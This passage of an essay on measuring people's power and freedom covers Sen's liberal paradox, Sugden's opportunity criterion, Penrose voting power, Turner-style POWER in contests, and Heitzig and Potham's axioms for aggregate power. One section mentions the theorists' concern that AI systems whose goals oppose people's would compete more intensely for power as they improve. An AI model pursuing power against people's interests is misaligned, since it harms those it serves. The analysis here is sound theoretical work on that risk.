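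| Situation | Sum of individual guarantees (bits) | Open to everyone together (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person chooses a shirt | 2 | 2 |
| Safe with two keys | 0 | 1 |
| Angelina's marriage | 0 | 1.58 |
| One-lane bridge, no rule | 0 | 2.81 |
| One-lane bridge, fixed slots that nobody can break | 2 | 2 |

An obvious repair is to also count what pairs and larger groups can guarantee, but the theorem covers only groups with no members in common. When groups share a member, their options can conflict. For example, Angelina and Edwin can guarantee one marriage, and Angelina and the judge can guarantee another, but she can't marry both. A lesser problem is the number of groups, since ten people form 1,023 of them.

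The last row assumes that nobody can break the norm. Peleg makes a similar assumption, since he considers only legal actions by individuals and groups. He treats obligations such as paying taxes as part of a society's constitution, and says his model does not cover illegal changes to the constitution, such as coups.

### Being able to respond

A weaker test is whether Ana could bring about a result once she knew what the others had chosen. Game theorists call this ability beta-effectivity, and the ability to guarantee a result alpha-effectivity. Ana can't guarantee that she crosses the bridge, but she can always cross if she first learns which slot Ben has taken. She fails even the weaker test for the safe, because she can't open it if Ben doesn't use his key.

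Options of this kind can conflict. Ben can match whatever shirt Ana wears if he sees it first, and Ana can differ from whatever shirt Ben wears if she sees his first. If both count as options, each person has 1 bit of power over whether the shirts match, and the total is 2 bits for a question with only two answers. The proof for guarantees does not apply here because it requires both sides to act at once on plans that don't depend on each other, while Ben's plan depends on Ana's shirt and Ana's plan depends on Ben's shirt.

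Ana and Ben can't both choose second. Peleg points out that if Ana dresses first and Ben sees her before he chooses, Ben can force a match, which he can't do when they dress at the same time. Both procedures let everyone choose their own shirt, but they distribute power differently. An assistant that tells Ben what Ana is wearing therefore changes what he can guarantee, even though both still have the same shirts to choose from.

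### The liberal paradox

Rights can conflict in a similar way if having a right means that one's preference decides between complete descriptions of what happens. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for making social choices can satisfy two modest principles for every possible set of preferences. The first is that society should not choose an outcome if there is another that everyone prefers. The second is that at least two people should each have some private matter in which their own preference decides.

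His example involved a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prudish man most wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let a less prudish man enjoy it. The second man most wants the prude to read it, but he would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that choice is his business, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. The other man would rather read it than have nobody read it, and that choice is his business, so his reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the other man reading it. Each of the three outcomes therefore ranks below one of the others, so letting each man decide his own business and following the preferences they share together rule out every choice.

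Gibbard's 1974 version, which Peleg analyses, does not depend on the principle about unanimous preferences. Suppose each person's preference decides between any two outcomes that differ only in the colour of that person's shirt. Ben wants to wear the same colour as Ana, and Ana wants to wear a different colour from Ben.

| Outcome | Loses to | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Both white | Ana blue, Ben white | Ana wants to differ |
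| Ana blue, Ben white | Both blue | Ben wants to match |
| Both blue | Ana white, Ben blue | Ana wants to differ |
| Ana white, Ben blue | Both white | Ben wants to match |

Again every outcome loses to another, although the two people have asked for nothing more than control over their own shirts.

The problem also affects Pettit's theory of domination, which Schmidt used to explain what is wrong with the locked room. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (2004), Christian List argues that freedom in Pettit's sense is formally very similar to Sen's condition about private matters, and therefore also conflicts with unanimous preferences.

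### Rights over one's own shirt

The usual reply is that both contradictions come from misdescribing the right. Ana has a right to put on either of her shirts, not a right to a world in which her shirt and Ben's differ. Peter Gärdenfors proposed a definition along these lines in 1981. As Peleg and Peters (2010) explain it in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms*, a set of outcomes is a right of a group if the group is legally entitled to have the final outcome fall in that set. Ana is entitled to an outcome in which her shirt is white, or to one in which it is blue, and Ben has the same rights over his own. These rights can't contradict each other, because any pair of choices produces one of the four outcomes.

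The game that remains has no stable outcome, because whichever way the shirts turn out, either Ana or Ben would have done better by choosing the other shirt. Peleg proves that this is true of every procedure that gives the two people exactly these powers. For example, both wearing white can't be stable. Ben can't force a match, so Ana must have some reply to what he is doing that makes the shirts differ, and she would prefer that. The other three outcomes fail for similar reasons. Peleg doesn't regard this as a paradox. Ana and Ben could choose at random, as people do in the game of matching pennies, or society could change the rules.

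The conflict with unanimous preferences remains in a milder form, as a prisoner's dilemma rather than the contradiction Sen found. Suppose Ana and Ben each like to wear white, but care more that the other should wear blue. Both will wear white, though both would be happier if both wore blue. Peleg derives a general version from work by Rajat Deb, Prasanta Pattanaik and Laura Razzolini. Whenever two people can each block the same outcome, there are preferences for which their separate choices can settle on a result that the group could improve on without making anyone worse off. As a pair, Ana and Ben can guarantee that both wear blue, so they can avoid the worse outcome if each can trust the other to keep the agreement.

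Peleg found a further obstacle for anyone who keeps Sen's definition. Some rules satisfy both Sen's condition on private matters and a weaker version of his principle about unanimous preferences, which requires society to choose an outcome if it is everybody's favourite. But no institution can ensure that the stable outcomes of people's own choices always coincide with the outcomes such a rule selects.

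A list of guarantees may miss part of what people mean by a right. Deb (2004), in *Rights as alternative game forms*, distinguishes protocol, autonomy and power as dimensions of rights in games where people move in turn. He finds a condition under which the effectivity function, the list of guarantees, captures everything about rights that matters. One can read the condition as a particular view of individual liberty, or as a rejection of the idea that only consequences count, so someone who disputes either could reasonably want more than the list.

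Individual power doesn't restrict goals to a person's own affairs, so Ana's score may include the goal of matching Ben's shirt. Restricting the goals would remove this source of conflict, but somebody would have to decide which affairs are Ana's own, which is easy for her shirt but hard for smoke from her chimney.

### Basu's objection to capability sets

People's achievements can conflict even when each person cares only about their own belongings. In 1987 the economist Kaushik Basu objected that Sen's capability sets can't be worked out one person at a time, because what one person can achieve depends on what others choose. Basu and López-Calva restate the objection using a market with two traders.

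Suppose Ana brings ten apples to market, Ben brings ten loaves, and an apple trades for a loaf. Each ends up with five apples and five loaves. Only ten loaves exist, and Ben has chosen to keep five, so Ana can have at most five apples and five loaves. Her textbook opportunity set still includes every mix of ten items, although she can't get the others, such as two apples and eight loaves.

A government can also easily enlarge such sets without helping anyone. Suppose it adds to Ben's set every bundle of goods that he likes less than the one he already chooses. Ben and Ana would both make the same choices as before, but a count of the options in their sets would show a large improvement.

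Basu and López-Calva's best example compares a cocktail party with a railway carriage. The party has a hundred guests and ten chairs. Most guests prefer to stand and chat, so one chair stays empty all evening, and it seems right to say that everyone is free to sit. The carriage has ten seats, and the railway has sold a hundred tickets for it. The passengers are polite and nobody wants to grab the last seat, so it too stays empty for the whole journey. Basu and López-Calva think it would be wrong to say that everyone in the carriage is free to sit, although people behave the same way in both cases.

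Measures based on expected behaviour give the party and the train the same scores, because in both places anyone who is standing would get the free seat if she tried. Averaging over the goals that other people might have would lower the scores, but by the same amount in both places unless the weights reflect what the passengers want. Distinguishing the train from the party requires some information about preferences, which empowerment and individual power were meant to avoid using. One could also deny that the cases differ in the way Basu and López-Calva think. A passenger who is prepared to be rude does get the seat, so perhaps she is free to sit and merely faces a social penalty.

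They mention two ways around the objection. The first is to describe the economy as a game, where nobody's available actions depend on what the others do. Ana can always ask for eight loaves, whether or not she gets them. This makes the description consistent, but what Ana gets still depends on Ben.

The other is to give up on capabilities for the time being and record what people actually achieve. The United Nations' Human Development Index and the Swedish surveys of living standards do this. It avoids the conflict, since whatever people have achieved together must have been possible together. But it no longer shows what else people could have done, which was the reason for measuring options. Basu and López-Calva give the example of someone who stays in Poland instead of going to Florida. She may have preferred Poland, lacked the money or failed to get a visa, and her achievements look the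 same in all three cases.

Other people also affect what someone can do through prices. Basu and López-Calva describe a model by Anthony Atkinson in which villagers can earn more if they have a bicycle to reach the next village. Suppose their earnings are spread evenly between $100 and $200 a month, a bicycle raises anyone's earnings by half, and supplying one costs $40 a month. Even the poorest villager would gain $50, so everybody should have a bicycle, and if suppliers compete, everybody gets one for $40. A monopolist who must charge a single price maximizes profit by charging $70, which excludes everyone earning less than $140. If earnings at the top later rise to $240, the most profitable price rises to $80. People earning between $140 and $160 then lose their bicycles, even though their own earnings have not changed.

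### Sugden's opportunity criterion

The economist Robert Sugden takes Basu's difficulty as a reason not to add up individual opportunities at all. In *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (2016), he doubts that the options a person doesn't choose from her budget set are available to her. In actual markets they usually are, but only because of features such as shops keeping stock on their shelves. He therefore asks instead whether there is any exchange that people might all want but lack the opportunity to make.

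His model has a fixed stock of goods, each owned by somebody at the start. An institution offers each person a set of possible trades. The offers meet the opportunity criterion if supply matches demand and they include every combination of trades that the stock of goods would allow, except those that would give somebody the same goods but less money than an offer she already has. A strong version of the criterion applies the same test to every group, using only what its members own.

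Unlike a count of guarantees, this criterion includes options that people can only achieve together. If Ana and Ben would both gain from a swap and the rules prevent it, the rules fail the criterion, even though neither could have guaranteed the swap alone. The bicycle monopolist also fails if the criterion is applied to production, because a villager who earns $120 would gain $60 from a bicycle that costs $40 to supply, and both sides would gain from a sale at $50.

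Sugden assumes almost nothing about preferences except that people always value more money. Their choices can be inconsistent and can depend on how the options are presented. He first proposed the criterion in *The opportunity criterion* (2004), which models rational traders who compete to profit from irrational customers. In equilibrium, the economy still satisfies the criterion.

Sugden's case for ignoring preferences resembles the case for measuring options without knowing what people want. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, which defends his 2018 book, he imagines a 30-year-old choosing a pension. She can judge that a larger pension is better without knowing whether she will spend it on a cruise, on care for dementia or on stray dogs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that people's welfare matters most, and that voluntary exchange can't justify itself.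 Sugden answered that he is advising citizens on what they could agree to, not judging what matters from some neutral viewpoint. This answer works best where more opportunity for one person takes nothing from anyone else. A worker whose wages pay for other people's larger pensions has less reason to agree.

The main theorem in Sugden's 2016 paper is that a market with one price for each good meets the strong criterion whenever supply matches demand. In any exchange within a group, whatever one member gains another gives up, so the members' net gains, valued at market prices, add up to zero. If somebody's net gain is negative, she is doing worse than the market would let her do, for instance by paying $3 for a loaf that she could buy for $2. If nobody's is negative, all are zero, and each member can already make her part of the exchange at market prices. Either way, the group isn't missing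 anything that all its members would accept.

A rough converse holds in large economies. Suppose Ana may sell loaves at $3 and buy them at $1, while Ben has to buy at $3 and sell at $1. With only these two people, the unfair arrangement passes the strong criterion, because any deal better for Ben would be worse for Ana than her current terms. Now add a second Ana and a second Ben on the same terms. The two Bens would both gain by trading a loaf with each other at $2, but the rules don't allow for that trade. Sugden proves that if an arrangement keeps passing however many copies of the economy one adds, it must come arbitrarily close to having a single price for each good. The theorems don't establish that such prices exist. Sugden gives conditions under which they do, including that total demand changes smoothly with prices, but defends those conditions only as plausible generalisations about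 behaviour.

### People who start with little

Sugden acknowledges that his criterion doesn't cover distribution. A competitive market meets it even when someone who owns nothing and has nothing to sell gets no offers. Ana could give this person a loaf, and he would gladly take it, but the criterion doesn't count the gift as a missing opportunity, because it would leave her with less money than selling the loaf, which she already has an offer to do. Hale's penniless worker has labour to sell, but if nobody wants it, he isn't missing any opportunity in Sugden's sense, even though the law keeps him away from all the food.

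A measure in bits does reflect the difference. Suppose loaves cost $2 at a shop that never runs out, and count only the whole loaves each person can buy. If Ana has $100 and Ben has nothing, she has 51 possible results and he has one, so the total is 5.67 bits. If each has $50, they have 26 possible results each and the total is 9.40 bits. The opportunity criterion can't rank these two distributions, because a competitive market passes it from either starting point. The criterion also gives only a pass or a fail, so it is little help in judging a reform that widens some people's opportunities and narrows others'. In his response to the six comments, Sugden extends the version in his book to compare how much opportunity different arrangements provide.

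The strong criterion also protects people's starting points. It applies to groups of one, so every person must be able to keep exactly what she began with. Suppose Ana has $100, and a tax moves $50 of it to Ben before a competitive market opens. This passes the ordinary criterion, because no further exchange would suit everybody. It fails the strong criterion, because Ana can no longer choose to keep her $100, unless we count her endowment as only the $50 left after the tax.

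## Theorems on total power in contests and in votes

Sugden's opportunity criterion doesn't measure people's total power. Theorists have calculated that total exactly for two simple situations: a contest in which whatever one player wins, the others lose, and a vote between two alternatives. In the contest, the total stays the same however unevenly the players share the winnings, as long as they make no mistakes. In the vote, the total is highest under majority rule.

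### Power in a contest

Jacob Stavrianos worked out the total for contests in 2021, with the AI researcher Alex Turner as his mentor. Turner had earlier measured a single agent's power by the reward it could get if it acted as well as possible, averaged over the goals it might have. He wrote this measure as POWER, in capitals, to keep it apart from the everyday word. Stavrianos extended it to several players by holding fixed what the others do:

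POWER of a player = average over her possible goals of [ the highest expected reward that any of her actions would bring, given the other players' strategies ]

A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the player's goal and on chance. The formula doesn't include the player's own strategy. Like individual power, POWER assumes that other people behave as expected, but it is measured in reward instead of bits. Turner recalled that he first considered counting only what a player could guarantee against everyone else's best efforts, but decided that this wasn't quite right.

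Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards add up to the same total c whatever happens, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. It adds up to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could expect to gain by changing only her own.

The best reward available to a player can't be lower than the reward she expects, because she could always carry on as she is. So the sum of everyone's POWER is at least the sum of their expected rewards, which is c. The two sums are equal only if no player has a better option than what she is already doing, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

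Matching pennies is the simplest example. Ana and Ben each show a coin. Ana wins if the coins match and Ben wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so c = 1. The last column gives the players' total empowerment over who wins, for comparison.

| Ana shows | Ben shows | Ana's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total POWER | Total empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails at random | Heads or tails at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
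| Always heads | Heads or tails at random | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always heads | Always tails | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When both choose at random, neither can win more than half the time, and this is the equilibrium. If Ana always shows heads, Ben could win every round by showing tails, but he wins only half of them if he keeps choosing at random. The half point he misses counts towards his POWER, because he could take it, and towards Ana's, because she still collects it. If both always show heads, Ana wins every round and Ben could win every round by switching, so their total POWER is 2, although only 1 point can be won. In Stavrianos's example, two chess beginners both have the power to win because each could beat the other's actual play, though only one of them can win.

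### What happens as players improve

Stavrianos concluded that total POWER tends to shrink as players improve, because better players make fewer mistakes for others to exploit. He called the tendency for one player's gain in POWER to be another's loss "power-scarcity". He and Turner had AI in mind, and the theorem suggests that if AI systems have goals opposed to people's, competition for power intensifies as the systems get better at using their opportunities.

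But the total doesn't have to decline steadily. Suppose Ana always shows heads and Ben, who has been choosing at random, notices and switches to tails. He now wins every round, but he has also become predictable, and Ana could win every round by switching to tails herself. The total rises from 1.5 to 2 even though Ben is playing better. In a two-player contest, each player's POWER depends only on how exploitable the other is. The total therefore falls when players become harder to exploit, not necessarily when they win more.

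Readers of the original post raised two objections. One reader thought the theorem only formalized something obvious, that playing a zero-sum game better leaves the other side less room. Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected the total to be constant however people played, and at first he didn't believe Stavrianos's result. The reader then admitted missing how the surplus arises, and became a little more enthusiastic.

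The other objection matters more for adding up power. By this measure, people have the most total power when everyone plays badly, which seems backwards. The reader suggested counting only each player's share of the total. Turner replied that our intuitions are wrong, because a bad player does give others opportunities. I think he is right about each player's power, but the reader is right about the sum. When both players always show heads, either one really can decide the winner, but they can't both do it. Anyone who tried to maximize total POWER would have a reason to keep people playing badly.

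Turner later added a warning that the rewards used to train an AI system don't specify its goals. The theorem holds for any players whose rewards add up to a constant, but applying it to a trained system requires knowing that system's goals.

### Shared and unrelated goals

Stavrianos and Turner conjectured that when players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the sum of the POWER each would have if everyone else did exactly what she wanted. If so, shared goals and strictly opposed goals would lie at opposite ends of a spectrum.

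The conjecture can't be true for every way of playing. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 1 if the safe with two keys opens. If neither turns a key, neither can open the safe by changing only their own action, so both have zero POWER. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though both would do better if they both turned their keys. Each would then have a POWER of 1. The conjecture therefore has to assume that the players coordinate as well as agree.

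The result for contests is also narrow, because the rewards must add up to c for every combination of goals the players might have. In a two-player game, Ben must therefore always want the opposite of what Ana wants. Suppose instead that each privately wants the coins either to match or to differ, with equal probability and independently of the other, and gets 1 if that happens. If both choose at random, the total is 1. But if Ben always shows heads, Ana can get her way every time, while Ben, who can't predict her coin, still gets his way half the time whatever he does. Neither has a reason to change, and the total is 1.5.

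So the total isn't fixed when goals are unrelated, even if the players make no mistakes. The theorem supports something like Steiner's claim that politics can only redistribute freedom, but only for people whose goals are strictly opposed. In other games, the same proof shows that the players' total POWER at equilibrium equals their total expected reward, so adding up their POWER is just another way of adding up how well they do.

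### The chance that one vote decides

Lionel Penrose proposed a different measure for voters in 1946. His work went largely unnoticed, and several people reinvented parts of it, including the American jurist John Banzhaf in 1965 (Felsenthal and Machover 2003, *A Priori Voting Power*). Penrose reasoned that a more powerful voter should be on the winning side more often. If everyone votes yes or no by coin flip, even a voter with no influence is on the winning side half the time, by luck. Penrose therefore measured a voter's power as 2r − 1, where r is the probability that she is on the winning side. This equals the probability that her vote decides the result.

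Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl are voting on a proposal. Under majority rule, Ana's vote decides the outcome if the other two disagree, which happens half the time. If the proposal needs everyone's support, her vote decides the outcome only if the other two both vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
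| Ana is dictator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unanimity needed to pass | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Power in this sense can differ greatly from the number of votes a voter holds. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017) describes a council whose three members have 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two make a majority, so all three have the same power. In the European Community's Council of Ministers between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg had one vote but no power, because its vote could not change the result, however the other countries voted.

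Ana's voting power is the average empowerment she would have over the result if she voted last, knowing how Ben and Carl had voted. She would have 1 bit when they disagreed and 0 bits when they agreed, or half a bit on average. Adding up all three people's voting power gives 1.5 bits, more than the 1 bit possible with two answers, because the sum treats each person as voting last and only one of them can. The same kind of overcount occurred in the example where Ben wants their shirts to match and Ana wants them to differ.

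Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding up voting power as if it were money. The sum has a meaning, but it isn't the power of the group. In the 1958 Council, France and Germany each had a power of 0.3125 and Belgium had 0.1875, for a total of 0.8125. If the three had agreed always to vote together, their bloc would have had a power of only 0.75.

### Why majority rule gives the highest total

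Each voter's power is the probability that she agrees with the result minus the probability that she disagrees. Total power is the average number of voters who get the result they voted for, minus the average number who don't. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, uses this to prove that no voting rule gives a higher total than simple majority. For any set of votes, the difference is largest when the bigger side wins, as it always does under majority rule. With three voters, the difference under majority rule is 3 in a quarter of cases and 1 in the rest, so total power is 1.5.

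The result goes back to Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley's *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979). Felsenthal and Machover (1999), in *Minimizing the mean majority deficit*, restate it in terms of a decision's shortfall, which is the size of the larger side minus the number of voters who agree with the result. Minimizing the average shortfall is equivalent to maximizing total voting power. For example, if one of three voters is a dictator, the other two both disagree with the dictator in a quarter of cases, and each time one fewer person gets their way than under majority rule. The average shortfall is therefore 0.25, which is half the difference between total voting power under majority rule (1.5) and under the dictator (1).

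The total under majority rule grows with the number of voters n, approximately as √(2n/π), while each voter's power shrinks as √(2/(πn)). With 101 voters, each has about an 8% chance of deciding the result, and the total is about 8. With a million, each has about a 0.08% chance, and the total is about 798. A dictator's total stays at 1 however many people there are. Among rules under which yes and no are equally likely to win, Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, shows that dictatorship has the lowest total of all. (Unanimity can fall below it because it so rarely lets anything pass.)

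A plain sum doesn't favour a dictator here because several people can be decisive at once. When three people split two to one, either member of the majority could have changed the result. If majority rule replaces Ana's dictatorship, she loses half her power, but Ben and Carl each gain as much as she loses.

Mossel also connects total voting power to how well a group pools information. Suppose one answer is correct, and everyone goes from guessing at random to being right 51% of the time. A dictator's decisions are then right 51% of the time. A majority vote among three people is right about 51.5% of the time, and among 101 people about 58%. For small improvements, the group's gain is each person's gain multiplied by total voting power.

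Adding a layer of representatives lowers the total, even when all voters remain equal. Suppose nine people vote in three districts of three, and each district sends a delegate who votes with its majority. A voter must be decisive in her district, and her delegate must be decisive among the three, so her power is ½ × ½ = 0.25 and the total is 2.25. In a direct vote, the total would be 2.46. In *Minimizing the threat of a positive majority deficit in two-tier voting systems*, Bovens and Beisbart (2011) found that for an odd number of voters in equal districts, the loss is greatest when the number of districts is close to the square root of the number of voters. In a large electorate, the greatest loss is about a fifth of the total. They cite the American presidential election of 2000, in which George W. Bush won the electoral college although Al Gore had 543,895 more votes.

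Majority rule's high total depends partly on the measure used. If Ana must vote without knowing how Ben and Carl will, her vote only raises the chance of her preferred result to 75%, which gives her 0.19 bits of empowerment. The three of them then have 0.57 bits in total, so adding up empowerment would favour a dictator, who has 1 bit because he doesn't need to know anything about the others.

Voting power is calculated as if everyone votes by coin flip, so Carl's is 0.5, the same as Ana's and Ben's, even if those two always vote alike and he never decides anything. Felsenthal and Machover defend the coin flips as a way to isolate the power that comes from the rule itself. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which doesn't ensure equal results.

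### Votes about who gets what

In an ordinary vote, everyone lives with the same result. If Ben and Carl both vote for a bridge and their village builds it, Ben's success takes nothing from Carl. Resources are different, because no one else can eat a loaf that Ana has eaten.

Felsenthal and Machover therefore distinguish I-power, a voter's influence over a shared outcome, from P-power, a voter's expected share of a fixed prize. Penrose's measure is a measure of I-power. The best-known measure of P-power is the Shapley–Shubik index, which Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954. A voter's score on this index is the chance that their support completes a winning side when voters join the yes side one at a time in random order. Each order has exactly one such voter, so the scores always add up to 1. Ana, Ben and Carl each score a third under both majority rule and unanimity, and a dictator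 scores 1.

Napel explains that both measures give voters with the same role the same score, give nothing to a voter who never makes a difference, and satisfy a technical condition on how scores behave when two rules are combined. Given these three conditions, requiring the scores to add up to 1 produces the Shapley–Shubik index, and requiring them to add up to the average number of decisive voters produces Penrose's measure. The theorem about majority rule therefore depends on a choice of total that makes sense for shared outcomes but not for prizes.

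Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl must divide $90 by majority vote. Ana and Ben can take $45 each and leave Carl with nothing, even though he has as much voting power as either of them and total voting power is as high as any rule can make it. If each person's reward is the money they get, the rewards always add up to 90, so Stavrianos's theorem applies. Total POWER is 90 at any equilibrium, whether all three share equally, two split the money or a dictator keeps everything, so the total gives no reason to prefer one of these outcomes to another.

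Measuring in bits what people can do with the money breaks the tie, but not always in favour of the poor. An equal split gave the higher total when the money bought loaves. But suppose two people have $100 between them and the only thing for sale is a $100 boat that can reach any of eight islands. If one of them has all $100, that person can stay at home or go to any island, and the total is 3.17 bits. If each has $50, neither can go anywhere, and the total is 0 bits.

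## Axioms for combining many people's power into one number

Simple addition of bits can favour the person who is already strong, as it did when it gave Ana priority on the bridge. A rule that favours the weak has to specify by how much. Heitzig and Potham define the aggregate power of a population as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over all the people and I is each person's individual power. The parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a positive number that sets how much more a bit counts for a person with little power than for one with much.

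When all options are sure, the formula's term for someone with k options simplifies to 1/k^ξ. With ξ = 1, this term is 1 for a person with no choice, 1/2 for a person with two options and 1/16 for a person with sixteen. If we call this term the person's penalty, P is highest when the sum of the penalties is lowest. New options always shrink a penalty but can't push it below zero, so giving more options to someone who has sixteen can reduce the total by at most 1/16.

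### How the axioms lead to the formula

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose this form largely for convenience. They wanted a sum with one term per person, and they wanted P to rise whenever power moved from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. Many formulas meet these conditions, and they chose one that welfare economists commonly use. In August 2026, they derived the same formula from nine axioms.

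| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P0, individualism | P depends only on people's individual power |
| P1, anonymity | It makes no difference who has which amount |
| P2 | P rises, without jumps, when anyone's power rises |
| P3, independence | Someone with the same power in two situations does not affect which ranks higher |
| P4, disempowerment focus | Adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged |
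| P5, delay invariance | Discounting all capabilities by the same factor never changes a ranking |
| P6, inequality aversion | Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, if the weaker one does not overtake |
| P7, limited trade-off | Some losses are too big for any gain to one equally powerful person to make up |
| P8, additivity | For a population of one, power over two unrelated matters adds up |

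Axioms P0 to P3 imply that P is some function of a sum with one term per person. P4 requires the term to be the same function of I for every population size and to approach zero as a person becomes all-powerful.

Because individual power is a logarithm, discounting everyone's chances by the same factor lowers each person's power by the same number of bits. For example, halving every chance lowers everyone's power by 2 bits. Under P5, the ranking of two situations must therefore stay the same when everyone loses the same number of bits. Only three kinds of term allow this: a rising exponential 2^(ξI), a straight line I, and −2^(−ξI), which rises towards zero and levels off.

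P6 rules out the straight line, which gives a plain sum that transfers between people don't change, and the rising exponential, which favours transfers to the more powerful. That leaves only −2^(−ξI). P7 rules out the same two shapes, because under either one a large enough gain to one person can make up for any loss to another. Heitzig and Potham use P6 or P7 for this step, but P4 is enough, because under either shape an all-powerful newcomer would make the total infinite. So anyone who objects to the formula's aversion to inequality has to reject P4 or P5 as well, although neither mentions inequality.

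The outer logarithm comes from P8. When one person's bits from two unrelated matters add, the corresponding penalties multiply, and only a logarithm turns that product back into a sum. The logarithm never changes how situations rank at a given moment, but it matters when Heitzig and Potham combine P over time.

They note that P8 can't hold for several people. Suppose Ana has two options at work and one at home, while Ben has one at work and two at home. Each has two combinations of options overall, so the penalties add up to 1 and P is 0. But P is −0.58 for work alone and −0.58 for home alone, for a total of −1.17. An assistant that handles only people's work would therefore treat Ben as less powerful than Ana, although they are equally well off overall.

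### A strong person and a weak person

Suppose one person has 16 options and another has 2, and an AI system could give either the first person 1,000 more options or the second person one more.

| Situation | Plain sum (bits) | Total penalty (ξ = 1) | P (ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 2 options | 5 | 0.563 | 0.83 |
| 1,016 and 2 options | 10.99 | 0.501 | 1.00 |
| 16 and 3 options | 5.58 | 0.396 | 1.34 |

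The plain sum favours the strong person by a wide margin, and would still favour them if they received nine new options instead of 1,000. P favours the weak person no matter how many options the strong person receives, because the strong person's penalty started at only 1/16.

When both people have many options, a smaller gain for one can make up for a loss to the other. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if someone with a large number of options loses one, it is enough for another person with the same number to gain two, or for a person with twice as many to gain five.

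They recommended ξ = 1 in 2025 because it protects a person's last remaining choice. Reducing someone from two options to one raises their penalty by 1/2. Another person who already has at least two options has a penalty of at most 1/2, and new options can never reduce it to zero, so no gain to that one person can make up for the loss.

### Where the protection fails

The protection at ξ = 1 can fail when several people gain at once. Suppose nine people have 16 options each, so their penalties total 9/16, and the weak person loses their last choice, which adds 1/2 to their penalty. If each of the nine ends up with more than 144 options, their total penalty falls by more than 1/2, so P rises despite the weak person's loss. With only eight such people, no gain could outweigh that loss.

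Gains to people who are themselves weak can outweigh one person's loss of choice much more easily. Suppose three people have two options each. Leaving one of them with a single option while giving the other two five each reduces the total penalty from 1.5 to 1.4. Under P with ξ = 1, it is therefore an improvement to take away one person's last choice so that two others can have three more options each.

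Heitzig and Potham show in a corollary that if k other people have 1 bit each, no gains to them can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0 as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against k others, ξ must therefore be at least log₂(k + 1), which is about 20 for a million people and 33 for eight billion. The same reasoning gives the limit when the others start with more than 1 bit. The table shows the largest number of people whose gains, however big, can't outweigh one person's loss of their last choice.

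| ξ | Others have 2 options each | Others have 16 each | Others have 1,024 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 512 |
| 2 | 3 | 192 | 786,432 |
| 3 | 7 | 3,584 | 940 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | over 10²⁴ | over 10⁶⁰ |

A modest ξ is thus enough to protect a weak person from large numbers of very strong people. A ξ of 20 or more is needed only to protect that person from large numbers of other weak people.

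Setting ξ that high lets a small loss to one person outweigh huge gains to many others. Suppose one person has 100 options and many others have 200 each. At ξ = 20, taking one option from the first person outweighs unlimited gains to about 233,000 of the others. Few people would call someone with 99 options badly off, or think that losing one option should block such gains.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and cite the corollary as an example. They defend it with the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura's idea of minimal individual rights, which holds that everyone should keep some small area of choice regardless of what others would gain.

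The formula captures this idea only in part, because it contains no minimum. By P5, only differences in bits matter. If everyone has 1,024 options and one person drops to 512, that person gets exactly the same protection as someone who drops to one option when everyone has two. Whatever the value of ξ, gains to enough other people can outweigh the loss. A guaranteed right, such as Ana's right to choose her own shirt, holds no matter how many people want to override it.

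### Why no setting protects against every number of people

Any formula that removes this weakness must give up something else. Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden showed in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) that anyone who accepts replication invariance must give the worst-off person full priority if they never let tiny gains to many well-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by that person. Full priority means favoring a tiny gain to the worst-off person even when it requires substantial sacrifices from any number of others.

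Replication invariance means that a ranking doesn't change when identical copies of everyone join the population. This is hard to object to, since a policy that is good for one village should be good for two identical villages. P satisfies it because copying everyone only doubles the total penalty. P does not give the worst-off full priority at any finite ξ, so tiny gains to enough well-off people can outweigh a large loss to the worst-off.

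Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, found a similar conflict that does not depend on replication invariance. It is between two principles that both sound moderate, here with made-up numbers on a scale of points:

- Giving a badly off person 10 points justifies taking 1 point from each well-off person, however many there are.
- Giving any three people 5 points each justifies taking 1 point from somebody else.

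Suppose a population has 6 badly off people and 198 well-off ones. We first apply the principle that protects the badly off six times, once for each badly off person. Each of them gains 10 points, and each well-off person loses 6. We then apply the other principle eleven times to each badly off person, each time taking 1 point from that person and giving 5 points each to three well-off people who have not yet gained. Each badly off person loses 11 points in this stage, and each well-off person gains 5. All 204 people end up 1 point worse off than when they started, although every step was acceptable under the principles.

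P avoids this contradiction by breaking both principles in some cases. Gains to enough well-off people can outweigh a loss to a badly off person, and gains to three people can't outweigh even a small loss to somebody weak if the three are powerful enough.

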